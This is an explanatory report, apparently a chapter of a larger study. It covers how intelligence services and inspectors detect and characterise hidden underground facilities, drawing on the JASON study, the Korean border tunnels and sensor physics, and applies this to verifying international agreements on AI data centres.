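Buried targets were a military problem before the Gulf War. Germany moved its V-2 rocket production underground near Nordhausen in 1943. *Underground Facilities* (Richelson, 2012) reports that British intelligence estimated output there at over thirty rockets a day by late 1944.

In 1991 American aircraft were quite successful against Iraq's cut-and-cover bunkers. Gary Curtin, the Air Force general who headed the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency, said other governments concluded that such bunkers were no longer strong enough and began building into mountains. The Space Review's *Out of sight but not out of mind* names Libya, North Korea and China among the countries that invested heavily in underground complexes after the war.

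Curtin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that intelligence was the biggest problem with tunnels (*The Threats Go Deep*, 1997). Analysts can watch a bunker being built in an open trench, but at a tunnel they see only the entrance and the rock that comes out. They can calculate the site's volume from the amount of rock, but learn little about its layout. For example, the 240,000 cubic metres removed from the reference facility could also have come from a single tunnel 8 m by 8 m and 3.75 km long. Sometimes analysts cannot find the rock either. A former intelligence analyst told The Space Review that he never worked out where the Soviet Union had dumped the rock from its tunnels.

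It was also difficult to determine what a buried facility was used for. Richelson describes the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad, which Iraq built as an air-raid shelter and later converted into a military command centre. In 1991 senior officers used it for communications while selected civilians slept on the top floor. American aircraft bombed it on 13 February and killed a number of the civilians.

Layout matters because bombs cannot reach deep halls. Curtin's deputy, George Ullrich, expected a new conventional penetrator to get through a few tens of feet of rock or reinforced concrete, but the reference facility had 142.5 m of cover. The agency therefore aimed for what it called "functional kill", putting a site out of action for a time by cutting its power, air or communications, or by blocking its entrances. This requires knowing where the cables, vents and entrances are.

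In 1997 the government set up the Underground Facility Analysis Center (UFAC) under the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Its staff grew from 20 to 240 by 2009, according to Richelson, who lists these participants:

- the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency
- the intelligence centre of US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations
- the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which has seismic and acoustic sensors
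- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which absorbed Curtin's agency in 1998
- the US Geological Survey

Scott Robertson of UFAC gives a slightly different list in *Tunnel warfare*, a letter to a magazine that had left the centre out of a February 2007 article. He counts the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as a component and the CIA as an outside partner. The difference may only reflect a change over time.

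According to Richelson, analysts first check whether a facility exists at the reported place, then work out what it is for. Next they try to learn its layout, staff, equipment and output. If the military may attack it, they also need to know the geology, the depth and the strength of the lining. The evidence comes from satellite images, intercepted messages, human sources and the press, as well as from the heat, vibration, fields and gases that earlier chapters cover. Foreign construction crews have been a particularly good source and have sometimes handed over blueprints, according to The Space Review.

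Since 2002 UFAC has worked with a research centre at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agency's director, James Tegnelia, said in written testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Technologies to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008) that UFAC supplied the intelligence and his agency supplied knowledge of how weapons affect tunnels and bunkers.

The centre's present status is unclear from official pages. An organisation list that the Defense Intelligence Agency had online in August 2025 names four regional intelligence centres but not UFAC, though UFAC could sit lower in the hierarchy. Martha Duncan, a retired Pentagon official, described it in The Steady State in 2025 as a working consortium. No official page seems to give its current staff, budget or membership.

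### The JASON study

DARPA asked JASON to look for new ways to detect and characterize underground facilities, especially with standoff and covert sensors, and to pick the technologies most worth funding. Happer and colleagues call a sensor covert if someone can place it outside a facility, perhaps by dropping it from an aircraft, and a casual observer would not notice it.

The panel read earlier studies, took briefings from agencies and companies, and added its own ideas. It ran no field tests, so its ratings are expert opinion. Some of the evidence came from contractors with an instrument to sell, such as Litton and Advanced Power Technologies.

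| Method | What it reveals | Working distance | Covert? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and change detection | Adits, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Power-line monitoring | Machinery, from current and voltage | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Effluents, nuclear work | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Laser: aircraft or satellite; geophone: up to 1 km | Yes | Promising |
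| Chemical and biological sensors | Traces of chemical or biological agents | On site | Maybe | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | On site | Maybe | Not promising |
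| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |

None of the four methods that measure size and shape underground was rated promising. Most of the promising methods detect the activity of people and machines, so they depend on the site being in use. Two of the five promising methods mainly detect traces of weapons production, which leaves images, power lines and vibration for finding a computing site.

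Induction was rated lowest because it needs closely spaced detectors, has trouble with groundwater, and can be defeated if a facility's operator lays chicken wire on or just under the surface. Active seismic imaging gives the best pictures, but it requires setting off charges or driving a vibrating truck over the site, which can't be done secretly at a foreign military site. As a last resort in an emergency, JASON suggested that aircraft could quietly drop geophones and then small bombs to generate the seismic waves.

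Passive seismic imaging would use waves from sources unrelated to the facility. Small earthquakes nearby are usually so rare that building an image could take years. Waves from distant earthquakes arrive more often, but at frequencies below 1 to 10 Hz. At 10 Hz a wave in rock is about 500 m long, 25 times the width of a reference hall. Happer and colleagues suggested sonic booms, mine blasts and heavy vehicles as alternatives and said these would need considerable research.

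The panel was optimistic about flying a gravity gradiometer on a drone but rated the instrument "uncertain" because it had only recently come out of secret submarine work. The table omits ordinary gravimeters, which the panel did not think promising for characterization because an operator has to take careful readings at many places and learns little beyond the presence of a void.

The table lists aircraft and satellites as platforms for laser vibration sensing, which looks too generous. The panel itself doubted the method's range, and the entry is consistent with those doubts only for strong vibration sources or where someone has already put mirrors on the ground.

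The ratings also depend on the need for secrecy. An inspector who has the host state's permission can use a vibrating truck, so the "No" rating for active seismic imaging no longer applies. Permission also removes many of the objections to gravimeters, which can find a void under level ground if the team has time to take a reading at every station.

### Why JASON favoured sensors near the site

Happer and colleagues concluded that standoff methods were feasible but mostly difficult, and that sensors placed close to the site offered a large payoff. This was mainly because nearly everything they examined, apart from images and spectroscopy, worked only within about a kilometre, and often within 100 m. Better lasers or antennas might extend this range, but the electronics, batteries and radio links that small unattended sensors need were improving quickly. Curtin's agency was already working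 on such sensors with Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

A sensor of this kind has to be small enough to hide, run for a long time on little power and send its data without giving itself away. Happer and colleagues worked through how this might be done for geophones:

- An aircraft drops them at night, each on a spike that drives into the ground and gives good contact.
- The analyst then needs each position to within about half a wavelength, or 10 m in rock and 1 m in soil at 250 Hz. Satellite positioning used too much power at the time and was barely accurate enough.
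- The sensor could instead carry a small radar reflector, perhaps inside a fake rock, which shows up as a bright point on an aircraft's radar image.
- Electronic switches on the reflector change how strongly it reflects, and the radar reads these changes as data. The sensor itself transmits nothing.

This link would carry tens to hundreds of bits a second. A geophone that takes 500 readings a second at 16 bits each produces 8,000 bits a second, so the sensor could not send its raw recording. It could instead calculate an averaged spectrum and send that. A spectrum covering 10 to 250 Hz in steps of 0.1 Hz has 2,400 values, which at 8 bits each would take a little over three minutes to send at 100 bits a second.

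Some sensors must be placed much more precisely. A chemical sensor works better the closer it is to a vent, and a power-line sensor may have to clamp around the line. The panel thought a very small drone launched from a larger aircraft might be able to place such sensors, and accepted that the other side could find the drone later.

Happer and colleagues recommended that DARPA show that arrays of standard geophones could locate a machine to within 10 m, which would be accurate enough to place a fan in a particular hall of the reference facility. This is an ambitious target in rock, where even the shortest useful wavelength is about 20 m. They also wanted a small covert geophone and a test of whether an airborne laser could detect a boring machine. Finally, they suggested investigating whether small magnetised patches on pumps or centrifuges could reveal the machines' positions once installed.

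They conceded that if an insider hid a navigation device on the boring machine, it would reveal far more about a facility's size and shape than any method they discussed. They also repeated the phrase "no silver bullets", which appears in almost every earlier report on the subject.

### The tunnels under the Korean border

The longest search that the panel described was in Korea. From 1974, hundreds of South Korean and American soldiers looked for tunnels that North Korea was digging under the demilitarized zone, the strip between North and South Korea. A United Nations Tunnel Negation Team led the work and had found four tunnels by 1990. The search was still going on when JASON studied it about seven years later, apparently without having found a fifth tunnel.

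The western tunnels were presumably dug for a planned attack towards Seoul. Those in the eastern mountains were harder to find and confirm, and search teams lost at least one drilling rig there. The teams studied aerial photographs, used seismic sensors to listen for digging, and drilled holes, often hundreds of feet deep. They lowered magnetometers into the holes and sent radio waves from one hole to another.

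Happer and colleagues attribute the four discoveries mainly to information from defectors and North Korean mistakes, along with some luck. Drilling and geophysics were mostly used to find a tunnel's exact position after a defector had given a rough one. The diggers knew that the other side was listening, and they blasted during nearby artillery practice so that the gunfire would mask the seismic signal.

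The length of the border helps explain why the searchers needed tips. A cross-borehole seismic survey for a tunnel 2 m high needs holes 20 m apart, which would mean about 12,500 holes along the roughly 250 km border. If each were 100 m deep, the drilling would total 1,250 km. A defector who could identify a 200 m stretch would reduce the number of holes to about ten.

Defectors reported that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If the four finds are among them, the searchers missed about two-thirds. The panel also inferred from the number of later incidents with North Korean infiltrators that other tunnels might still be in use. It concluded, partly from experience in Vietnam, that underground structures are very hard to find, especially below about 30 m, even with access on the ground, aircraft overhead and many years of effort.

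The Korean case is the most useful in the open record, because it includes a rough count of the tunnels the searchers missed and because they had full access to their own side of the border. But the account is only three pages long and omits the number of holes drilled and the number of false alarms. A finished infiltration tunnel is also unusually hard to find, because it is narrow and quiet and needs no power supply. The reference facility, by contrast, has to shed up to 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, so the Korean result probably understates the chance of finding a working industrial site. The evidence on the value of defectors should apply better to such a site, which needs many builders and suppliers because of its size.

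### Later studies and programmes

Several military studies after 1999 addressed parts of the problem. Sepp, an Air Force officer and former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, studied deeply buried facilities for the Air War College. Richelson's document collection includes another Air War College paper, on searching for such sites with gravity gradiometers, and an Army research report on simulating ground vibration.

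It also includes a report for the Air Force's research office on "time-exposure acoustics", which builds on JASON's idea of sensor arrays. A computer takes long recordings from many sensors, picks a point underground, and corrects each recording for the time a wave takes to travel from that point to the sensor. If a machine is running there, the corrected signals add up for as long as the recording lasts, much as a long exposure brings out a faint star. Repeating this for every point gives an image of where the noise comes from. The method needs sensors on the ground above the site and a good estimate of the wave speed.

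The Army ran trials over tunnels in Arizona and Afghanistan and later fielded a portable detection system. This work dealt with shallow tunnels that its troops could reach. DARPA seems to have published no trial that shows how well a covert sensor array works at deep sites in hostile countries.

The National Research Council's 2005 weapons study also described obstacles to finding underground facilities. Strategic sites typically have duplicate ventilation, power and communications, so a searcher who finds one vent or cable may not have found them all. Their owners use camouflage and decoys, and some put bunkers beneath ordinary buildings. The Council's examples include a two-level command centre under a six-storey army headquarters in a city of 750,000 and a biological weapons bunker inside a civilian research complex. In both cases, satellite images would show a building with an obvious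 reason to be there.

In August 2007 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent a team to the Tora Bora region of Afghanistan to inspect caves that American aircraft had bombed. In March 2008 Tegnelia told the Senate that recent field assessments showed less progress against buried targets than his agency had believed, and that "the defense is prevailing". That passage of his statement does not name Tora Bora, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth* plausibly links it to the cave inspections.

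The Defense Science Board had completed its study of how to strike underground targets by January 2025, but public information does not show whether the board considered the sensing problem solved.

### Iran, and what stays secret

The American strikes of June 2025 hit some of the best-known underground sites in the world. UN nuclear inspectors had been visiting Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow for years. Richelson reports that in early 2012 diplomats could say that 348 centrifuges were running at Fordow, which no sensor outside the mountain would have revealed. Even so, there was a dispute over how much damage the bombing had done. A DIA assessment leaked, and the president insisted on "total obliteration". Duncan, a former DIA official defending her old agency, argued that it was too early for definite conclusions. Her point that such assessments take time still agrees with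 the experience at Tora Bora.

The dispute over damage shows little about how well the planners knew the tunnels. The target data for the 2025 and 2026 strikes are classified, so outsiders cannot compare the planners' assumed layouts with the real ones.

Officials also choose what to release. In early 2012, news reports said the Pentagon had concluded that its largest conventional bomb could not destroy some of Iran's buried sites. On 1 March, The Washington Post quoted officials who said the plant near Qom was "not impregnable". An article in The Space Review suggested that the government had planted the Post story as a message to Iran, Israel or both.

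Secrecy distorts the record in both directions. An agency that finds a site with a new sensor has good reason to keep quiet, because the owner would otherwise learn what to hide, while contractors publicise trials that went well. The growth in known strategic sites reported by the National Research Council shows that American intelligence was still finding facilities in 2005. It does not show how many of those finds began with a satellite image, an intercepted call or an engineer who disclosed the site, or how many sites remain unknown.

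Classified geophones record the same ground noise as commercial ones, and classified gravimeters are subject to the same uncertainty about a hill's density. The open literature is therefore a fair guide to what a single instrument can measure at a given distance, but a poor one to how often an intelligence service finds a hidden site. Finding a site also depends on informants, intercepted messages and years of archived images, and Korea is the only public case with even a rough success rate.

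## Conditions that weaken each method

A survey can miss a facility that exists. Searchers in Korea drilled and listened for years without finding most of the tunnels that defectors had described. What a negative result rules out depends on the weakest signal the instruments could have detected at that place on that day, so an inspector should report that limit with every negative result. For example, a gravimeter with a 10 microgal limit would detect a compact void 200 m down if more than about 60,000 tonnes of rock were missing. A blank map rules out a void of that size, which is less than a tenth of the reference facility, but not a smaller one.

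### Depth

The table shows results from the formulas in earlier chapters for the reference facility at its own depth and at two greater depths. Signals that depth does not weaken are listed first.

| Signal | How it changes with depth | 150 m | 300 m | 600 m | Error or detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the exhaust vent | Not at all | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | About 2 °C |
| Field 100 m from the supply cable, per ampere of imbalance | Not at all | 2,000 picoteslas | 2,000 | 2,000 | Set by other power lines |
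| Sinking of the surface, fractured granite | Slowly | 3.7 mm | 2.9 mm | 1.6 mm | About 3 mm |
| Ground speed from one watt of vibration at 30 Hz (micrometres per second) | Inversely with distance, plus absorption | 1.3–1.5 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.13–0.29 | 0.0016 in noisy countryside, 0.07 in a town |
| Gravity anomaly | Nearly as the square | 128 microgals | 43 | 12 | 10 |
| Gravity gradient | Nearly as the cube | 12 eotvos | 2.5 | 0.4 | About 15 in the Wuhan trial |
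| Field of one set of copper bars | As the cube | 70 picoteslas | 9 | 1 | Set by the grid |
| Disturbance of an electric current | Nearly as the cube | 1% | 0.2% | 0.03% | Several per cent |
| Seismic echo at 250 Hz, share left after absorption | Exponentially | 1–22% | 0.01–5% | Under 0.2% | Depends on ground noise |
| Muon exposure to reveal one hall, 1 m² detector below it | Rises steeply | 1 day | 3 weeks | 17 months | – |
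| Ground-penetrating radar | Exponentially | No echo | No echo | No echo | About 45 m deep in fairly dry granite |

The values in the settlement row fall slowly with depth because rock under twice the pressure closes in about twice as much. They are calculated as if fractured granite did not get stiffer with depth. It usually does, so the last two values are probably too high.

The muon exposure times may be too short. In *Monte Carlo Characterization of the Cosmic Ray Muon Flux*, Gadey, Chatzidakis and Farsoni (2019) simulated muons under 300 to 500 m of rock and got less than half the rate assumed here for 300 m, which would more than double the exposure time. But they also found that their fitted curve for shallower and similar depths lies 10 to 60% below measurements, so the true time is probably between the two estimates.

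A gravity map that shows no anomaly is good evidence against halls 300 m under level ground, but almost no evidence against halls at 600 m. Seismic surveys can partly make up for depth by using lower frequencies. At 50 Hz, the echo from 600 m keeps 2 to 29% of its amplitude after absorption, but the wavelength is 100 m, so the four halls would appear as one object at best.

Inspectors can also deal with depth by studying the parts of the site that have to reach the surface. A ramp that descends at one in ten needs 1.5 km to reach 150 m and 6 km to reach 600 m. If the tunnel is 8 m wide and 8 m high, digging the longer ramp removes 384,000 cubic metres of rock, more than digging the halls. In total, the builders would have to dump about 1.7 million tonnes of rock at the deeper site, compared with 0.9 million at the shallower one. A level adit driven into a mountain is an exception, because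 the overburden can increase without a longer tunnel.

### Quieter machines and noisier surroundings

Machines that put a hundredth as much power into the rock move the ground a tenth as fast, so a searcher must get much closer to detect them. Ten times as much background noise has the same effect.

The next table gives the weakest steady 30 Hz source that a geophone directly above it could detect in an hour, assuming strong absorption and the noise levels used earlier.

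| Depth of the machine | Noisy countryside | Town |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 2 microwatts | 3 milliwatts |
| 300 m | 11 microwatts | 22 milliwatts |
| 600 m | 140 microwatts | 270 milliwatts |

The well-balanced pump considered earlier puts about 14 microwatts into granite. In the countryside, an hour of recording with no line in the spectrum therefore rules out even one such pump at 150 m. In a town, the same result rules out only a group of about 220 or more such pumps running together at that distance. At 600 m under a town, it rules out almost none of the equipment a computing site would contain.

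Longer recordings help only slowly, because the weakest detectable line falls with the fourth root of the recording time. Sixteen hours of data only halve it compared with one hour. Reducing the noise helps more, so inspectors should record at night and on public holidays, when traffic and factories stop. If a declared factory nearby causes most of the noise, they can also ask its owner to shut it down for an hour.

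Detecting a hum does not identify its source. Teague and colleagues discuss this problem for underwater microphones, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same 100 or 120 Hz tone as a data centre's transformers. To tell them apart, they propose checking the pattern of harmonics, whether the source stays in one place, and whether there is a declared installation at that location. The last test also works on land, but it requires a complete list of declared machinery.

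Magnetic surveys lose range in the same way. If an overhead line 1 km away carries the same current as the reference facility's buried cable, the field from one ampere of imbalance in the cable is stronger than the line's field only within about 330 m of the cable. The field from the balanced current is stronger only within about 135 m. The inspector has to fly or walk closely spaced paths, then compare each peak with the utility's cable map.

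The gravity signal from the halls is the same whether or not the pumps are running, and whether the site lies under a desert or a steelworks, because the same 650,000 tonnes of rock are missing. Surveying is harder in a town because traffic shakes the gravimeter, so readings take longer. Cellars also affect the readings. One that is 10 m square and 3 m deep lowers the reading 10 m from its centre by about 6 microgals. Inspectors can measure a cellar and subtract its effect, which they cannot do with an unknown hum.

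### Old mines and natural caves

Reusing an old void weakens the methods that detect excavation and its effects. The work produces little or no rock to dump and may need no blasting, and the ground above may have stopped moving decades ago. Satellite images from before and after would show few of the changes that revealed the work at Pickaxe Mountain.

Gravity, radar and electrical surveys are less useful when a facility is inside a mine. They may all detect the void, but the owner can truthfully say that it is a mine. Gravity surveys also cannot show whether the void is in use, because 3,000 tonnes of equipment in the reference facility's halls would shrink the anomaly by only about 0.6 microgal.

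Large voids in hard rock are fairly common. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, reports that engineers have built numerous unsupported cavities of more than 200,000 cubic metres, close to the reference facility's 240,000. Limestone areas also have natural caves, which do not appear in any company's plans.

Working mines also cause tremors, so a record of blasting in a mining district is not by itself evidence of a secret underground hall. Leith notes that sudden rock failures in some deep mines can exceed magnitude 5. In July 2000, the standard seismic tests misclassified a 100-ton calibration explosion as an earthquake.

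The owner of a mine still has to explain its heat, power use, traffic and vibration. An abandoned mine needs almost no electricity, and a working mine should use roughly as much as its operations require. Lifting 10,000 tonnes of ore a day from 600 m takes about 0.7 MW, and pumping out 100 litres of water a second from that depth takes about 0.6 MW. Grinding the ore might take about another 10 MW, and ventilation a few more. If the mine draws 100 MW beyond this, an inspector can ask what the extra power is for.

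Leith's remedy was a database of mining regions and underground construction, along with voluntary declarations of large caverns and deep mining areas. Declarations narrow the list of places to visit, but they need checking. In two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, companies' announcements about sites in Ajman and Memphis did not match the activity visible from orbit.

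Inspectors can check a declared mine from inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency already compares nuclear plants with their declared designs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same at data centres to look for hidden rooms. In a mine, a team would walk the tunnels with the plans, look for sealed or unmapped passages, and compare the declared volume with the gravity anomaly. Old plans are often incomplete, so a mismatch is a reason to look further, not proof of cheating.

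### Baselines and repeat measurements

Inspectors can best deal with difficult geology and old mines by taking baseline measurements before anything has changed, because subtracting these from later measurements removes their effects. For this reason, Happer and colleagues recommended collecting visible, infrared and radar images of suspect areas as early as possible.

Comparing a gravity survey with an earlier baseline can reveal new halls if they are shallow enough. If each survey has an error of 10 microgals, the difference between the two has an error of about 14 microgals. Four new halls at a depth of 150 m would change the peak by nine times that error, and a single new hall by nearly three times. At 600 m, even four halls would change it by less than the error. Changes in groundwater also affect the comparison. If the water table rises by 1 m in soil with 20% pore space, gravity increases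 by about 8 microgals, so the inspectors should repeat the survey in the same season and measure the water level in nearby wells.

In a declared mine, instruments could stay in place between visits. Mine operators already use geophones to follow the small tremors that occur when digging shifts the load on the rock. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011) describes a plan to install geophones in a former gold mine in South Dakota before digging a physics laboratory there, to provide a baseline. Those geophones were for safety, but a network meant to catch secret digging would also have to distinguish it from the mine's ordinary work.

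A muon detector could also be left below the declared galleries. Gadey and colleagues estimate that a small detector under 400 m of rock would need 30 to 40 days to detect the removal of rock equivalent to 2 m of water. By their own formula, however, this would change the count of about 30 muons a day by only 0.7%, and the change would take nearly two years to equal one standard deviation. A new hall 15 m high that filled the detector's view would raise the count by about 15%, which would reach three standard deviations in about two weeks.

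Comparison with a baseline cannot reveal a site that already existed when inspectors made the baseline. Teague and colleagues point out the same limit for seabed sites, where later satellite images will show no sign of a cable laid before an agreement takes effect. Archived radar and optical images can extend the baseline back by years. To find sites older than the archive, inspectors depend on signals from their operation.

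### What a 100 MW load cannot avoid

A 100 MW site must release as heat all the energy it takes in. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* equates 700 MW with the demand of 300,000 homes, so the reference facility uses as much as about 43,000 homes. Running at full power for a year, it would consume 876 GWh, which is less than 0.2% of the total in a country that uses 500 TWh a year and too little to notice in national statistics. The load should be clear in the records of the one substation that feeds the site, if inspectors can get them.

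A facility's heat cannot stay underground for long, because rock absorbs little of it. Even a flooded mine with 10 million cubic metres of water would warm by 20 °C in about three months. After that, the heat has to reach the air, a river or the sea.

Weakening one of these signals tends to strengthen another:

- Cooler exhaust is harder to pick out with an infrared camera, but halving its temperature rise doubles the air flow. Through the same shaft, that takes eight times the fan power, or 16 MW instead of 2 MW. By the fan-noise rule given earlier, the sound rises by 9 decibels.
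- Discharging the heat into water removes the hot vent but warms a river or a stretch of coast, and the pumps add their own vibration.
- Generating power on site removes the supply cable from the magnetic map, but the generators give off more waste heat than the computers do. If their fuel came by road, it would take about 26 tankers of 20 tonnes a day.

When one method finds nothing, inspectors should turn to the method that covers the alternative. If a thermal survey finds no vent, they should check the water next, and if grid records show no load, they should look for fuel and combustion gases. This does not guarantee detection, because the second signal may be somewhere nobody is looking.

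Satellite detection also depends on a facility's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW for data centres in general. It argues that as violations require less computing, finding hidden capacity is the first part of an agreement to fail. A 1 MW site would need a vent of only about 4 square metres. That would fill a third of a 3.5 m pixel and raise its temperature reading by about 6.5 °C, an increase that a boiler flue could also cause.

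Combining methods strengthens the evidence only if they fail for different reasons. Switching the site off removes the fan noise, the machine vibration and the cable's field at once, and the vent soon cools, so four negative results on such a day are little more informative than one. Similarly, an old mine can explain positive results from gravity, radar and electrical surveys. A better combination is a gravity survey, which works with the power off, and several months of heat or electricity records, which an old void does not explain.

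Even a strong result from that combination shows only a large void and a large load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the computing power of a site in plain view, and it relies on company filings and chip supply as well as images. For a buried site, inspectors would have to go inside and look at the machines.

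## Searching a territory and confirming a suspected site

Inspectors must know which mountain to enter before they can go inside. Many countries are far larger than the 100 km by 100 km region used so far, so the calculations here assume one hidden site in a territory of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea.

### What each method covers in a day

The table turns the sensor spacings from earlier chapters into coverage rates, on these assumptions:

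- Aircraft fly at 60 metres a second for eight hours every day.
- HotSat-2 takes ten scenes a night for the search, and one in three is free of cloud.
- One gravity crew measures 50 stations a day.
- Eight pairs of people take four days to move 160 geophones, then record for one day.
- Ten muon detectors stacked in one borehole finish in five weeks, which is a favourable case.

| Method | Spacing | Coverage per day | Time for 100,000 km² | Time for a 10 km² valley |
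|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite, HotSat-2 | 3.5 m pixels | 53 km² | 5 years | One clear night |
| Thermal satellite, one Landsat | 100 m pixels | 2,100 km² | 48 days | 48 days |
| InSAR, Sentinel-1 | One point per steady reflector | 8,300 km² | 2 years, for 61 images | 2 years, or none with archived images |
| Airborne gravity gradiometry | Lines 250 m apart | 430 km² | 8 months | 11 minutes |
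| Airborne magnetics, for power cables | Lines 2 km apart | 3,500 km² | 1 month | A few minutes |
| Microgravity, one crew | Stations 100 m apart | 0.5 km² | 550 years | 20 days |
| Seismic array, 160 geophones | 1.2 km apart | 46 km² | 6 years | 2 days |
| Muon detectors, one set of ten | Boreholes 210 m apart | 0.001 km² | 250,000 years | 25 years |

Adding crews shortens these times in proportion, but a hundred gravity crews would still need five and a half years. A muon survey would need 2.6 million boreholes regardless of how many detector sets were used.

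Landsat and the two airborne methods could cover the territory within a year, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse overflight, which leaves only satellites unless the agreement grants flights. The quick methods produce the most false alarms. At the thresholds used earlier, Landsat would flag about 550,000 places without a vent, and InSAR about 400,000 stable squares. The gradiometer would flag 230,000 or 1,500, depending on which published error figure is right.

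The price of ordinary satellite photographs is a smaller obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering the whole territory once would cost $1.5 million at $15 and $30 million at $300, which a government could afford.

### The odds that an alarm is real

Suppose a method has a 90% chance of flagging the hidden site and produces one false alarm for every 10 square kilometres, a rate between the two figures for the gradiometer. Across the territory, searchers should expect 0.9 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.9 ÷ 10,000.9, or about 1 in 11,000.

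The searchers then use a second method, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, on the square kilometre around each alarm. It flags about a tenth of the empty squares by chance, leaving 1,000 false alarms. Both methods detect the real site with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so each remaining alarm has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being real.

Each further method multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the result depends mostly on the size of the initial search area. The last row of the table assumes a 50% chance that the valley contains a site.

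| Area searched | Chance an alarm is real after one method | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km², one site | 0.009% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 km², one site | 0.9% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 10 km² valley, even odds of a site | 31% | 80% | 97% |

The second method also has to be fast. One crew with a gravimeter would take 55 years to check 10,000 separate square kilometres at 100 stations each. Each added test also misses some real sites, and after three methods the chance that the hidden site is still on the list falls to 73%.

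The calculation optimistically assumes that the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. A pumping station is warm, hums and has a power cable, so it can set off both. If one in five of the first method's false alarms comes from places like that, and all of them also set off the second method, 2,000 of those false alarms remain, along with 800 others. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 1 in 3,500, so the second method improves the odds by a factor of three instead of nine.

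### From a lead to an entrance

Searchers do better to start with evidence about goods, money and people, because it can lead them to a place without a survey of the whole country.

Chip records can help determine whether there is a hidden cluster to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it traced to their owners. They expect that more work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would fill 18 to 20 reference facilities.

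The limit is weaker than it looks, because a known owner can still hide where its chips are. A state that hides a computing site may well control the company that bought the chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. They cite the precedent of Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks arms buyers before and after shipment. They also propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. A buried site needs transformers, pumps and large fans too, so an order for these that matches no declared building is another lead. An evader could use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips to avoid detection.

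Records like these may show that a country has 50,000 chips too many, but not where they are. Electricity data can help narrow down the location. A steady 100 MW load can have an innocent explanation. For example, the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines that average 75 MW each. But the utility knows which customer each substation serves, so the list of unexplained large loads should be short.

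The operator could avoid the public grid by building next to a power station. Scher and Thiergart also note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and conclude that a state could probably generate that much power in secret.

Images of construction can then link a load or a purchase to a place. The 240,000 cubic metres of granite dug out for the reference facility would swell to perhaps 360,000 once broken up. A heap of it 10 m high would cover 3.6 hectares, or 360 pixels in the free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. An analyst could see such a heap growing, though quarries produce similar heaps.

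Epoch AI's searches for ordinary data centres show how much the first lead matters. It learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across two others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

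Epoch AI's list of data centers covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Most of the remainder is probably not hidden, since the list concentrates on large American sites opened since 2024. These figures show how much a small team can find with public sources, but they are weak evidence of how well it would do against a state that conceals a site.

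Informants can supply the location directly, as defectors did in Korea. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection, modelled on the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three people shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government can stop staff at its hidden site from contacting inspectors. Builders may be easier to reach than the engineers who arrive later, because there are more of them and they move on to other jobs.

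Once the leads have reduced the territory to a few places, overhead sensing becomes practical. Ground surveys follow, then entry.

Entry to a suspected site may be the hardest step to arrange. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the standard agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give it very limited means of showing that a state has no undeclared nuclear sites. The agency has the right to make special inspections when its other evidence is insufficient, but it rarely does, because most governments and experts consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation.

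Geophysics adds most when inspectors are confirming a suspected site. A door in a hillside on a satellite image might just be the entrance to a mine. If a gravity map also shows several hundred thousand tonnes of missing rock behind the door, and geophones record a steady hum, the inspectors have a much stronger case for being let in. They can also use these measurements to decide where to drill if the owner refuses to open the door.

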